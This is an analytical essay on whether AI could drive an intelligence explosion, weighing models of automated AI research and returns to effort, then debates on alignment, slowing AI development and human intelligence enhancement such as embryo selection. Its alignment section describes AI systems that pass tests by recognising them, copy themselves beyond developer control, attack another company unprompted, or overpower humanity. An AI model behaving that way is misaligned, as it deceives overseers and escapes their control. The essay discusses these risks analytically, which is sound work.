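François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, that a person's circumstances limit what intelligence can accomplish. He estimated that about seven million people have an IQ above 150 and observed that very few of them achieve anything notable. He also argued that science is already a self-improving system, since its discoveries become tools for further discoveries, but that it has made only linear progress while the effort going into it has grown exponentially. His reasons were that the remaining problems are harder, larger fields are harder to coordinate, and each generation has more to learn before it can contribute.

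He overstates his point about gifted people. Of the 320 people in Stanley's study who were in the top 0.01 per cent, 44 per cent earned a doctorate and 15 per cent earned a patent, both many times the general rate. But he is right about circumstances, as the olympiad contestants from poor countries show.

Chollet's argument about linear progress is better, although he had no agreed way to measure progress. He describes exponential investment producing linear improvement, a pattern Yudkowsky himself had written about in 2002.

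Yudkowsky replied in December 2017. He argued that differences between people are tiny compared with the difference between people and chimpanzees, so the lives of gifted people reveal little about much greater intelligence. He also argued, much as he had in his 1998 answer to Hanson, that people have not been able to use their discoveries to build themselves better brains, whereas a self-improving AI could.

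The reply is a convincing criticism of Chollet's analogy, but it doesn't show that better minds would escape the rising difficulty. In the model where steps aren't checked, if effort grows tenfold every 50 years, both researchers progress linearly, but the one with *p* = 0.98 progresses nearly five times as fast as the one with *p* = 0.909. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the pace. For progress to keep accelerating, researchers would have to keep reducing their error rate. Writing, statistics and computers have presumably reduced it already, but if Chollet is right about the history, those improvements were only enough to keep progress steady.

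## Automated AI research: a million researcher-years in a month

Chollet and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2017 about a self-improving AI that nobody had built. Forecasters have since tried to put numbers on one. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems gradually take over the work of designing better AI systems. In October 2027 of the scenario, the company runs 330,000 copies of an AI researcher, each thinking 57 times as fast as a person. In that one month they do

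330,000 × 57 ÷ 12 ≈ 1.6 million researcher-years

of work. Most of it presumably goes into inventing superintelligence, an AI much better than the best person at every mental task, which arrives in December. Taken at face value, this makes superintelligence a million-year problem, and the company solves it mainly with speed and quantity.

### One long line of thought or many short ones

A million researchers working for a year can't complete as long a chain of reasoning as one researcher working for a million years. A month at 57 times human speed gives each copy 57 months, or 4.75 years, of thought. Copies can hand their notes to one another, but the longest chain of reasoning they can complete together is still 4.75 years, however many copies there are.

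Suppose a problem takes 1,000 steps, each of which requires a month of thought and the result of the previous step. One person would need 83 years, and a million people would need just as long. A single AI copy running at 57 times human speed would need about a year and a half.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky considered the returns to faster brains separately from the returns to more brains. One fast mind can do the work of several slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but adding slow minds does not speed up reasoning in which each thought depends on the last.

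In most research, people can divide only some of the work among themselves. Economists often represent the parallel penalty by assuming that *N* researchers working at once are worth *N*^*a* researchers, where *a* is between 0 and 1. The table applies this to the month in the scenario.

| Exponent *a* | What 330,000 copies are worth | Researcher-years in the month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 330,000 | 1.6 million |
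| 0.9 | 93,000 | 440,000 |
| 0.7 | 7,300 | 35,000 |
| 0.5 | 574 | 2,700 |
| 0.3 | 45 | 215 |
| 0 (nothing divides) | 1 | 4.75 |

With an exponent of 0.5, the month is equivalent to about 2,700 years of one person's work, less than a five-hundredth of the headline figure. Nobody has measured the exponent for a workforce like this. Copies of one program could share results quickly and would need no training, which would raise the exponent. But they would also tend to have the same ideas and blind spots, as KataGo did when it played against itself, which would lower it.

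The penalty also applies to human teams. At an exponent of 0.5, a team of 100 people does only as much as ten people working alone, so it would need about 270 years to match the month of automated research. If the penalty applied to neither, the team would need nearly 16,000 years.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors assume a much larger loss than this. In their scenario, in September 2027, 300,000 copies think about 50 times as fast as people, but algorithmic progress is also only about 50 times faster than it would be with human researchers alone. An exponent of 0.5 would give a speed-up of over 800 if OpenBrain would otherwise have had 1,000 researchers. The 1,000 is my assumption, and 500 or 2,000 would support the same point.

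The scenario's figure of 50 is no higher than the copies' speed alone would give, as if the extra copies added nothing. In the scenario, this is because OpenBrain is short of chips for experiments.

A month at that pace produces about four years of ordinary progress. The 1.6 million researcher-years therefore measure how much thinking the company uses, not how much people working more slowly would have needed for the same problem.

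### Whether each improvement speeds up the next

The scenario's pace also depends on whether progress speeds up further progress. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, gives a simple model in which AI systems do all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and only the software improves. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but each further improvement is harder to find.

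In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

Now suppose the second doubling requires only three papers and the third requires four and a half. The second then takes 1.5 months and the third about 1.1 months. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so in theory an unlimited number of them fit into eight months.

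Eth and Davidson summarize the difference in one number, *r*, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the first example *r* is about 0.6, and in the second it is about 1.7. The dividing line is 1, because at that value each doubling needs twice as much work and has twice as many researchers to do it. More generally,

length of next doubling / length of last doubling = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

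The table shows how long ten doublings, or an improvement of about a thousand times, would take if the first took a month.

| *r* | Next doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 4.5 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times | 4.8 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 months |
| 4 | 0.59 times | 2.5 months |

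Even an *r* of 0.7 would allow five doublings in the first ten months. Eventually *r* has to fall, since there must be a limit to what software can do on a fixed set of chips, but nobody knows how far away that limit is.

Researchers can estimate *r* from history by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Forethought collected such estimates, most of them by Epoch AI.

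| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning to play Atari games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is especially rough. It comes from dividing a typical 28 per cent annual gain in efficiency by 7 per cent annual growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. Eth and Davidson give more weight to image recognition, then raise the estimate because it leaves out improvements made after training and abilities that earlier systems lacked. Their best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4.

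They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because the number of chips grew throughout the period they studied and may account for some of the progress. In the table above, those values correspond to 85 years and just over three months. The model makes clear what an explosion would require, but the evidence on *r* is too weak to predict one.

The estimates at least don't need a further deduction for the parallel penalty if it is the same for AI systems as for human researchers, because they come from counts of real researchers who were already getting in one another's way.

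### How long one round takes

In the model, new software takes effect at once, but training the next system can take months in practice. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms could also shorten training. If efficiency improved thirtyfold, for example, a company could use a factor of three to finish training sooner and the remaining factor of ten to build a more capable system.

In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord examines how far this can go. He calls the time each round of improvement takes the "generation time". If no round can take less than a week, at most about 52 fit into a year, and 52 finite improvements produce a finite result, however large each one is. The infinite growth in Eth and Davidson's second example requires the generation time to shrink towards zero.

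The time each round takes also has to shrink quickly enough for the total to stay finite. If successive rounds take 1 month, 1/2 a month, 1/3 of a month and so on, the total still grows without limit, and no finite improvement per round would be large enough to produce infinite growth in a finite time. If each round takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, the total is finite, and even tiny improvements could add up to infinite growth within it, provided they didn't shrink too fast.

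Ord doesn't expect generation times to approach zero. An AI system might rewrite its own prompts and tools in seconds, but those are a small part of what makes it capable, and the gains would soon run out. Training a new model takes months, and developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades.

Suppose the first round takes six months, each later round is 10 per cent shorter than the one before, and no round can take less than a month. Each round doubles capability. Rounds reach the one-month minimum after 17 rounds, a little over four years from the start. From then on, growth is exponential, with capability doubling every month instead of every six, until it reaches some other limit.

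This makes an infinite explosion unlikely, but it does less to rule out a fast one. Ord points out that if AI made research only ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

He also notes that models like Eth and Davidson's usually measure efficiency, so they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with a company gaining more and more researchers of the same ability. He regards their results as a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also make their successors smarter. This is a serious gap for the million-year claim because that claim is about quality, which the models barely address.

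### Researchers waiting for chips

AI researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it, so they have to wait for computing time, much as biologists wait for cells to grow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments accounted for about 90 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, with the final training runs taking the rest.

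AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company will use 35 per cent of its computing power for experiments in 2027 and only 6 per cent to run its AI researchers. Adding more researchers therefore takes relatively little computing power, but most of their ideas still have to wait until chips are available to test them.

Because the speed-up cannot exceed 1/*w*, a speed-up of 50 is possible only if unavoidable waiting made up no more than 2 per cent of the original research time. This would require either that human AI researchers hardly ever wait for an experiment that matters, which seems wrong, or that the AI researchers find ways to do without nearly all of those experiments.

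*My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), by the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, sets out the dispute. Smarter researchers can use chips more efficiently, and roughly half of AI progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms. Sceptics answer that finding better algorithms also takes experiments. The AI researchers might learn to manage with fewer experiments, but perhaps only once they were already smarter than people, and the intelligence explosion was supposed to explain how they became that smart.

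Economists describe how well one input can replace another by a number called the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If labour *L* and chips *C* start with equal importance, one standard formula is

research output = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*C*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

The table shows what a thousand times as much labour would achieve with the same chips.

| Elasticity *σ* | Research output |
|---|---|
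| 2.6 | about 330 times as much |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | no gain |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from four AI companies. One version of their calculation gave about 2.6. The other, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, gave close to zero. These are the top and bottom rows of the table, so the best available data are consistent with both an enormous gain and none. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the Cunningham paper, which calls the findings inconclusive.

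There are reasons to doubt the bottom row. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, so small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Forethought adds that careful AI researchers could catch bugs before a run starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear.

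Hans Gundlach and colleagues, however, estimated that algorithms for the first stage of training improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scales but only 1.5 at small ones. If many improvements work only on very large models, researchers may miss them in small experiments and, with a fixed number of chips, may be unable to use them.

### Research taste

AI researchers use "research taste" to mean skill at choosing which experiments to run. It is a form of quality, and it matters most when chips are scarce, because a researcher with better taste learns more from the same number of experiments.

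The group behind the scenario, now called the AI Futures Project, gave taste its own place in a forecasting model in late 2025. In simplified form,

research progress = number of experiments × research taste

Labour and chips together determine the number of experiments, and research taste multiplies the result. In the table's row for *σ* = 0.5, multiplying labour by either a thousand or a million doubles the number of experiments. Doubling taste also doubles progress, with no extra labour. In this case, doubling taste has the same effect as multiplying labour by at least a thousand, which is the kind of trade-off the million-year claim depends on. If *σ* is 2.6, doubling taste has the same effect as only about three times as much labour.

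The same effect appears in the scenario's own figures.

| Month of 2027 | AI researchers | Speed-up of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| March | 200,000 | 4 times |
| June | 250,000 | 10 times |
| September | 300,000 | about 50 times |

In March the copies are superhuman programmers with mediocre research taste. They do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human programmers working 30 times as fast, yet research progress is only four times faster. Between June and September the number of copies rises by a fifth and the speed-up in progress rises fivefold, partly because the copies think faster but mainly because a new model is better at research than any person. These figures are forecasts, so they show what *AI 2027* assumes about quality but are not evidence that it is right.

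Taste may also be the hardest skill to train. In the scenario, it lags behind coding because research decisions take longer to show results and there are fewer examples to learn from. Board-game programs learned judgement from millions of quick trials, which a model learning to plan month-long experiments would not have.

Anthropic has published one direct comparison of decisions about AI research by Claude and by human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. That is a real improvement in taste, but its effect on progress depends on how much better the chosen experiments were, which the win rate doesn't measure.

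### Thirty researcher-years or a million

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks nearly all the labour in the scenario might be unnecessary. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that large language models will never become superintelligent, and that somebody will eventually discover a different kind of AI that learns more like the brain does. He guesses that once such a system does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take another 0 to 30 researcher-years. The scenario's AI researchers do over 50,000 times the upper end of that range in October alone.

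Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building it fit in a small part of a rather small genome. Evolution had little time to change the design after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which it evolved for. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack, and that AI companies are compensating with huge amounts of computing and labour.

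He also thinks such an AI wouldn't need separate research for each new task. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot in a few hours without anyone redesigning their brain, and the kind of general learner he expects could do the same.

One of the scenario's co-authors replied that frontier AI already receives hundreds or perhaps a few thousand researcher-years of relevant work every year. The gap between the first really useful AI and superintelligence seemed to him larger than one year of current progress, so he expected closing it to take thousands of researcher-years at the very least, with much of that work going into ideas that fail. He thought there was roughly a one in twenty chance of progress as fast as Byrnes describes.

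Both estimates are largely guesses, and they have different starting points. Byrnes starts counting after somebody has found the new approach and made it work a little. By his own account, researchers have already spent decades and billions of dollars looking for it. The small genome shows that a short design exists, but a short design can be very hard to find. For example, finding a program of only 60 bits by trying every possibility can take decades.

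Byrnes anticipated the objection that someone would have found such a powerful idea already. He replied that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a $1 million prize, and that the proof might still turn out to be elegant. He expected language models to help find the new kind of AI only as ordinary software tools do. His example has since become awkward for that view, because Alpöge's claimed proof of the hypothesis relied on a language model for key steps.

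If he is right about the missing idea, it is a strict bottleneck, and a million researcher-years spent refining language models could be worth less than one good insight. His argument doesn't show that *slightly* smarter researchers would have that insight much sooner. They might, but so might a larger number of ordinary researchers trying more unfashionable approaches.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

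The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the whole family of growth models. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) he argues that an intelligence explosion requires machine intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate for a long time, which is a strong assumption that needs strong evidence, and that its supporters have not supplied it. He also gives reasons to expect growth to slow:

- Good ideas become harder to find, as the falling productivity of chip research shows.
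- A process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part allows.
- Computing needs materials and energy, and transistors cannot shrink for ever.
- Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess ratings.

The first point is true, but *r* already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. For example, the 18-fold increase in chip researchers is just over four doublings, and over the same period the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 19 times, which is more than four doublings of output for each doubling of effort. Forethought reports estimates of 5 to 7 for computing hardware, though it warns that they may be somewhat high. Although research productivity fell steeply, these returns would have been enough for progress to accelerate if the chips had been doing the research themselves.

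Ord answers the point about chess by noting that Elo ratings are a logarithm of playing strength. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in rating, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, and both descriptions are correct. This weakens Thorstad's argument that progress is linear, but it equally weakens claims that AI is improving exponentially, since those also depend on the choice of scale.

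Thorstad's argument about slow parts is harder to answer. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple case in which training a model involves two necessary processes and AI can improve only one of them. If each uses half the computing, reducing the first one's share to zero only halves the total. Progress spurts and then stalls until AI can improve the second process too. They expect spurts like this, with the largest gains in work that is easy to check.

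His argument is therefore strong against unlimited growth but weaker against a few years of very fast progress. If a company improved its software a thousandfold and progress then stopped, he would be right about the long run, but the world would still have changed a great deal.

### What AI companies have measured

Some evidence has come from inside the companies since 2026. Anthropic reported in September that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The company has not found a sustained doubling in the overall pace of progress.

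These two results fit together. If AI did 26 per cent of the work in no time at all and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Doubling the pace this way would require AI to take over half the work. (AI also helps people with the work they still lead, so the true figure could be higher, but Claude's share does take time and supervision.)

Other measures have risen much faster. Cunningham and colleagues list several:

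- Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.
- Anthropic's own staff put the figure at about 4.
- The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- At OpenAI, the share of research computing that went on AI coding rose a hundredfold in six months.

None of these figures measures scientific progress. People can misjudge their own productivity, extra code is not always useful, and the last figure is a cost. The trend is clearly upward, but AI may help less with long research projects than with the tasks that are easiest to count. In RE-Bench, AI agents outperformed human experts at two hours but trailed them at 32.

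Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress is already feeding on itself. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

returns to research × gain in research per point of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. For the first number they use 1, since both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. For the third they use 6.5, from the historical link between computing power and scores on the index. The second number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

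To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave researchers no benefit at the start and multiplied their productivity by four at the end, as Anthropic's staff reported:

ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.09

That is 9 per cent per point, well short of the 15 per cent threshold. Reaching it over the same 16 points would have required researchers to become nearly 12 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think four is very likely an overestimate. If the true figure was two, the gain was about 4 per cent per point.

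However, the result depends on when the gain occurred. If the whole fourfold increase had come in the last eight points, the recent rate would be about 17 per cent per point, which is already over the threshold. There is no evidence that this happened, but the Cunningham paper says the gain per point has been increasing. The threshold is equally uncertain, since an *r* of 2 would halve it and an *r* of 0.5 would double it.

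An acceleration might also be hard to notice when it begins. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology, where it is the number of people each patient infects. The AI version compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and improvements build on one another when it exceeds 1. An epidemic can have a reproduction number above 1 while few people are infected, and AI research could likewise become self-amplifying before anyone noticed a change of pace. Progress can also be rapid without this feedback, for instance when companies buy more chips.

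## Making AI safe: more time or smarter researchers

If AI systems take over AI research, people will need to be able to trust them. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants more time to work on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects today's researchers to fail even if they had a century, and wants smarter people to try. Anthropic has begun giving some alignment work to its own models.

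### Passing every test and failing later

A researcher with an idea for making models more honest can use it to train a small model and see within hours whether the model lies less. This test is an intermediate check, but a method can pass every such check on weaker systems and still fail on a stronger one. The stronger system may recognise a test and behave well only until it ends. It may write plans or computer code that its supervisors can't judge. It may also have options that the weaker systems lacked, such as copying itself to computers outside its developer's control.

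People may not get a second attempt if the system that fails is powerful enough to stop them from correcting it. This concern is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the book's website, describes alignment as probably solvable in principle but far beyond what today's researchers could manage "on the first critical try".

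If the problem with 145 steps allows only one attempt, a researcher with *p* = 0.909 has a one in a million chance of success, and waiting doesn't help unless it makes that attempt better. A researcher with *p* = 0.98 would still fail about 95 per cent of the time. To succeed nine times in ten, someone would need *p* = 0.9993, or one mistake in about 1,400 steps. If alignment is like this, *slightly* smarter researchers would probably fail too.

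Making AI safe may allow for trial and error, since companies release a somewhat stronger model every few months and learn from its faults. If dangerous abilities arrive gradually, each model partly tests the methods that will be used on the next. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system able to overpower humanity would differ from every earlier one in the most important way, because nobody could have safely tested the methods on a system with that ability.

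### Amodei's extra year or two

In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gained "even an extra year or two" and researchers used that time to advance alignment.

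According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder wants time for companies to improve their day-to-day operations, work on alignment, study what happens inside models, and test them for longer.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, a researcher can learn much more in a year once there is a suitable model to study, which is a good reason not to judge a slowdown by its length alone. But if much stronger systems will fail in ways that current ones can't, the same objection applies to current models, and an extra year studying them may teach researchers little about the failures that matter.

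Amodei's specific proposals would gain less than a year or two. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would include a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait voluntarily. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, estimated the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model.

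| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians are very uncertain. The second row also assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model. Two months is a sixth of the shorter delay Amodei asked for, though he also proposed other measures.

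Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI helping on safety. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so he wants companies to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so great. They therefore disagree about both politics and how hard alignment is, and a forecasting model can't resolve either disagreement.

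### A hundred years and the wrong answer

Yudkowsky doubts that even a very long pause would be enough to make AI safe. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes his guess that ordinary alignment researchers given a hundred years would pick "a plausible-sounding non-solution", with fatal results. A thousand researchers would do 100,000 researcher-years of work in that time.

He predicts that the researchers would accept a wrong answer, not that they would never find a right one. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 would work on a superintelligence, and the researchers accept every proposal that would work but also 5 per cent of those that wouldn't. The formula for imperfect tests of a language model's answers then gives the first proposal they accept only a 2 per cent chance of working, however long they took to find it. The table changes one assumption at a time.

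| Change | Chance that the accepted proposal works |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| One proposal in 100 would work | 17% |
| Two independent reviews, each passing 5% of bad proposals | 29% |
| Three independent reviews | 89% |

Smarter researchers might have better ideas and review them better. But ordinary researchers can use extra time for more reviews, and in this example three reviews help far more than a tenfold improvement in ideas. Yudkowsky's pessimism is justified only if the reviewers tend to miss the same mistakes. KataGo's repeated failure to see a losing position shows that this is possible. Scientists have overcome shared mistakes before, such as those about continental drift, but they had new measurements to help them. Alignment researchers might get the decisive measurement too late.

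In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares make the more general point that a problem may be too hard for the best scientists, or too hard to solve in the time available: "Nature isn't a game that only gives humanity “fair” challenges". They also reject handing such a problem to AI, because a system able to solve what the best researchers can't would itself be "smart enough to be dangerous", and people would have no way to check its proposals. They think more intelligent humans would be safer, because people start with roughly human values.

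A problem can certainly be too hard for ordinary people, but it doesn't follow that moderately smarter people would solve it, and I find that second claim less convincing. Anyone who believes that even a very capable AI researcher would fail also needs to explain why an enhanced human would succeed.

### Benson-Tilsen's survey

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, compared ways to make people much more intelligent, including selecting or editing genes before birth, editing genes in adult brains, implanting electronics, transplanting nerve cells and copying a brain onto a computer. He attached numbers to the methods but called the numbers made up, so they are best read as his opinions.

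Benson-Tilsen starts from an objection called Algernon's law, after a short story about a mouse whose surgically enhanced intelligence doesn't last. The objection is that if evolution could easily have made a change that raised intelligence, but didn't, the change probably has some other drawback. He lists several ways around this. People could select more strongly than nature does, invent designs that evolution never reached, or use resources our ancestors lacked. For example, a brain that burned more energy would have been a serious handicap in a famine, but is hardly one for people with plenty of food.

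Benson-Tilsen is looking for large gains, so his proposals don't depend on the claim that slightly smarter researchers would be enough. He favours working with genes before birth because he thinks it is likely to work technically and because it would also prevent disease. It is the only method on the list whose gains anyone can estimate from existing data.

### Choosing among 2, 10 or 100 embryos

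Fertility clinics can already read an embryo's DNA before placing it in the womb. A genetic predictor adds up the small effects of many thousands of variants to estimate a trait such as IQ, and parents can choose the embryo with the highest score. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman, a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Nick Bostrom estimated how much IQ this would add on average, compared with choosing an embryo at random. They assumed the predictor would capture all the genetic effects that add together.

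The gain depends on how far the best of several random draws lies above the average. This is 0.56 standard deviations for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs between siblings, so

average gain in IQ points = *m* × 15 × √(*R*²/2)

where *m* is one of those three numbers, 15 is the standard deviation of IQ and *R*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the predictor explains.

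| Share of variation explained | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 points | 3.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 14% | 2.2 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 50% (Shulman and Bostrom) | 4.2 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Real predictors are still well short of the bottom row. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated the realistic gain at about 2.5 points, which is close to the top row for a typical number of embryos. In 2024 the *Guardian* reported that the American company Heliospect was telling couples to expect more than six points from ten embryos. That would require a predictor that explains about 14 per cent of the variation, as in the middle row, and predicts differences between siblings as well as it does between strangers. Predictors also work less well for people without European ancestry, because most of the data come from Europeans.

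The number of embryos is another limit. A round of fertility treatment usually produces only a few usable embryos, and choosing from a hundred instead of ten increases the gain by only about 60 per cent.

Even with a perfect predictor, embryo selection would probably not produce a generation of researchers better than today's best. Suppose two researchers, each with an IQ of 160, have a child. If additive genetic effects explain half of the variation in IQ, as in the bottom row, the child's expected IQ is about 130, halfway between the parents' IQ and the population average. Choosing the best of ten embryos raises that to about 142, and choosing the best of a hundred raises it to about 149, so the average child would still score below the parents, though some would score above them.

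Embryo selection would do more to increase the number of gifted people. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If everyone's IQ rose by 11.5 points, that share would be about nine times as large, and with the 3.6-point gain in the top row, it would roughly double. So embryo selection would mainly produce more researchers of a kind that already exists, which would put more people to work on finding a missing idea.

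Much larger gains would require repeated selection. Scientists would turn cells from the chosen embryo into eggs and sperm, combine them to make new embryos and choose again, without waiting for anyone to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom thought five rounds of choosing one in ten might add up to 65 points, though they expected diminishing returns. Scientists have produced mice from eggs and sperm grown this way, but not human babies. Nobody knows whether such extreme combinations of genes would produce healthy brains, and the only real test would be to create children with them.

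### A pause until 2050

A child born in 2027 from an embryo chosen in 2026 will be 23 in 2050, just old enough to start research. Waiting for such children to grow up therefore requires a pause roughly 12 to 24 times as long as the one Amodei wants. If powerful AI arrives before then, they will be too late to help make it safe.

So enhancement by this route is one possible use of a pause rather than a substitute for one, and ordinary researchers would have the same 24 years to work. The children could also choose other careers. If one in a thousand chose alignment, producing 100 researchers would take 100,000 births.

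Enhancing adults would avoid most of the delay. Bostrom (2008) reported in *Smart Policy* that drugs and other biomedical methods typically improved test performance by 10 to 20 per cent at best. Their effects are often broad, and even the 1 per cent gain in his calculation about the world's scientists would be valuable. But such gains would not produce the transformed researchers Yudkowsky has in mind. Bostrom blamed some of the slow progress on the licensing system, which approves drugs for treating diseases and makes it hard to develop them for healthy people.

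Smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner. Suppose ordinary researchers would build it in 30 years and work out how to control it in 45. If enhancement makes both kinds of research 1.5 times as fast, they build it in 20 years and learn to control it in 30, which is still too late. Enhancement helps only if it speeds up safety research more than AI development.

Smarter researchers may help alignment more than they help AI development. AI developers can usually measure whether a change makes a model more capable, while alignment researchers may not learn whether their method works until the end. As in the problem of 145 steps, better thinking helps most when nobody can check the work along the way. But this advantage disappears if building superintelligence depends on one missing idea, as Steven Byrnes believes, because enhanced researchers might find that idea before they solve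 alignment.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen argues that enhancing human intelligence would probably reduce the risk of human extinction. He uses the reversal test, which Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006 to expose status quo bias. He reasons that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the best one, so more intelligence would probably help.

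The first premise is the weak point. A less intelligent humanity might take centuries longer to build dangerous AI, or never build it, so someone who thinks AI is the main threat could reasonably say that such a humanity would be safer. The argument also assumes that everyone's intelligence would change at once, but the first enhanced people would be a small group, and it would matter a lot who employed them.

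Intelligence also doesn't guarantee caution. The physicists who built the atomic bomb were among the most gifted people alive, and many of them regretted the result. Amodei worked on the risks of AI years before he founded a company that builds it. He argues that a careful company can pull its competitors towards better practices, which may be true. But people who understood the danger well have still chosen to build the technology, and competition would put the same pressure on smarter people. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that enhanced researchers might see more clearly which plans won't work, but nobody has evidence either way.

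Some ways of increasing intelligence might also change a person's values. Choosing among a couple's own embryos produces an ordinary child with ordinary motives, but someone with a heavily altered brain is less certain to have such motives. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Benson-Tilsen's survey points out that it isn't obvious how to increase intelligence without changing a mind's preferences, in people as well as machines.

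Embryo selection also raises ethical objections unrelated to AI. Some people believe that discarding embryos is wrong. Critics of eugenics fear that parents will come to be expected to select embryos, especially if a government wants more researchers. The philosopher Michael Sandel argues that designing children damages parents' willingness to accept them as they come. Another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, argues instead that parents should choose the child likely to have the best life out of those they could have. Bostrom suggested that the state might subsidise enhancement for the poor, as it does education, so that the rich aren't the only ones to benefit. A subsidy would make access fairer, but it wouldn't answer Sandel's objection, and it could add to the pressure on parents.

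### Ten faults and 28 human researchers

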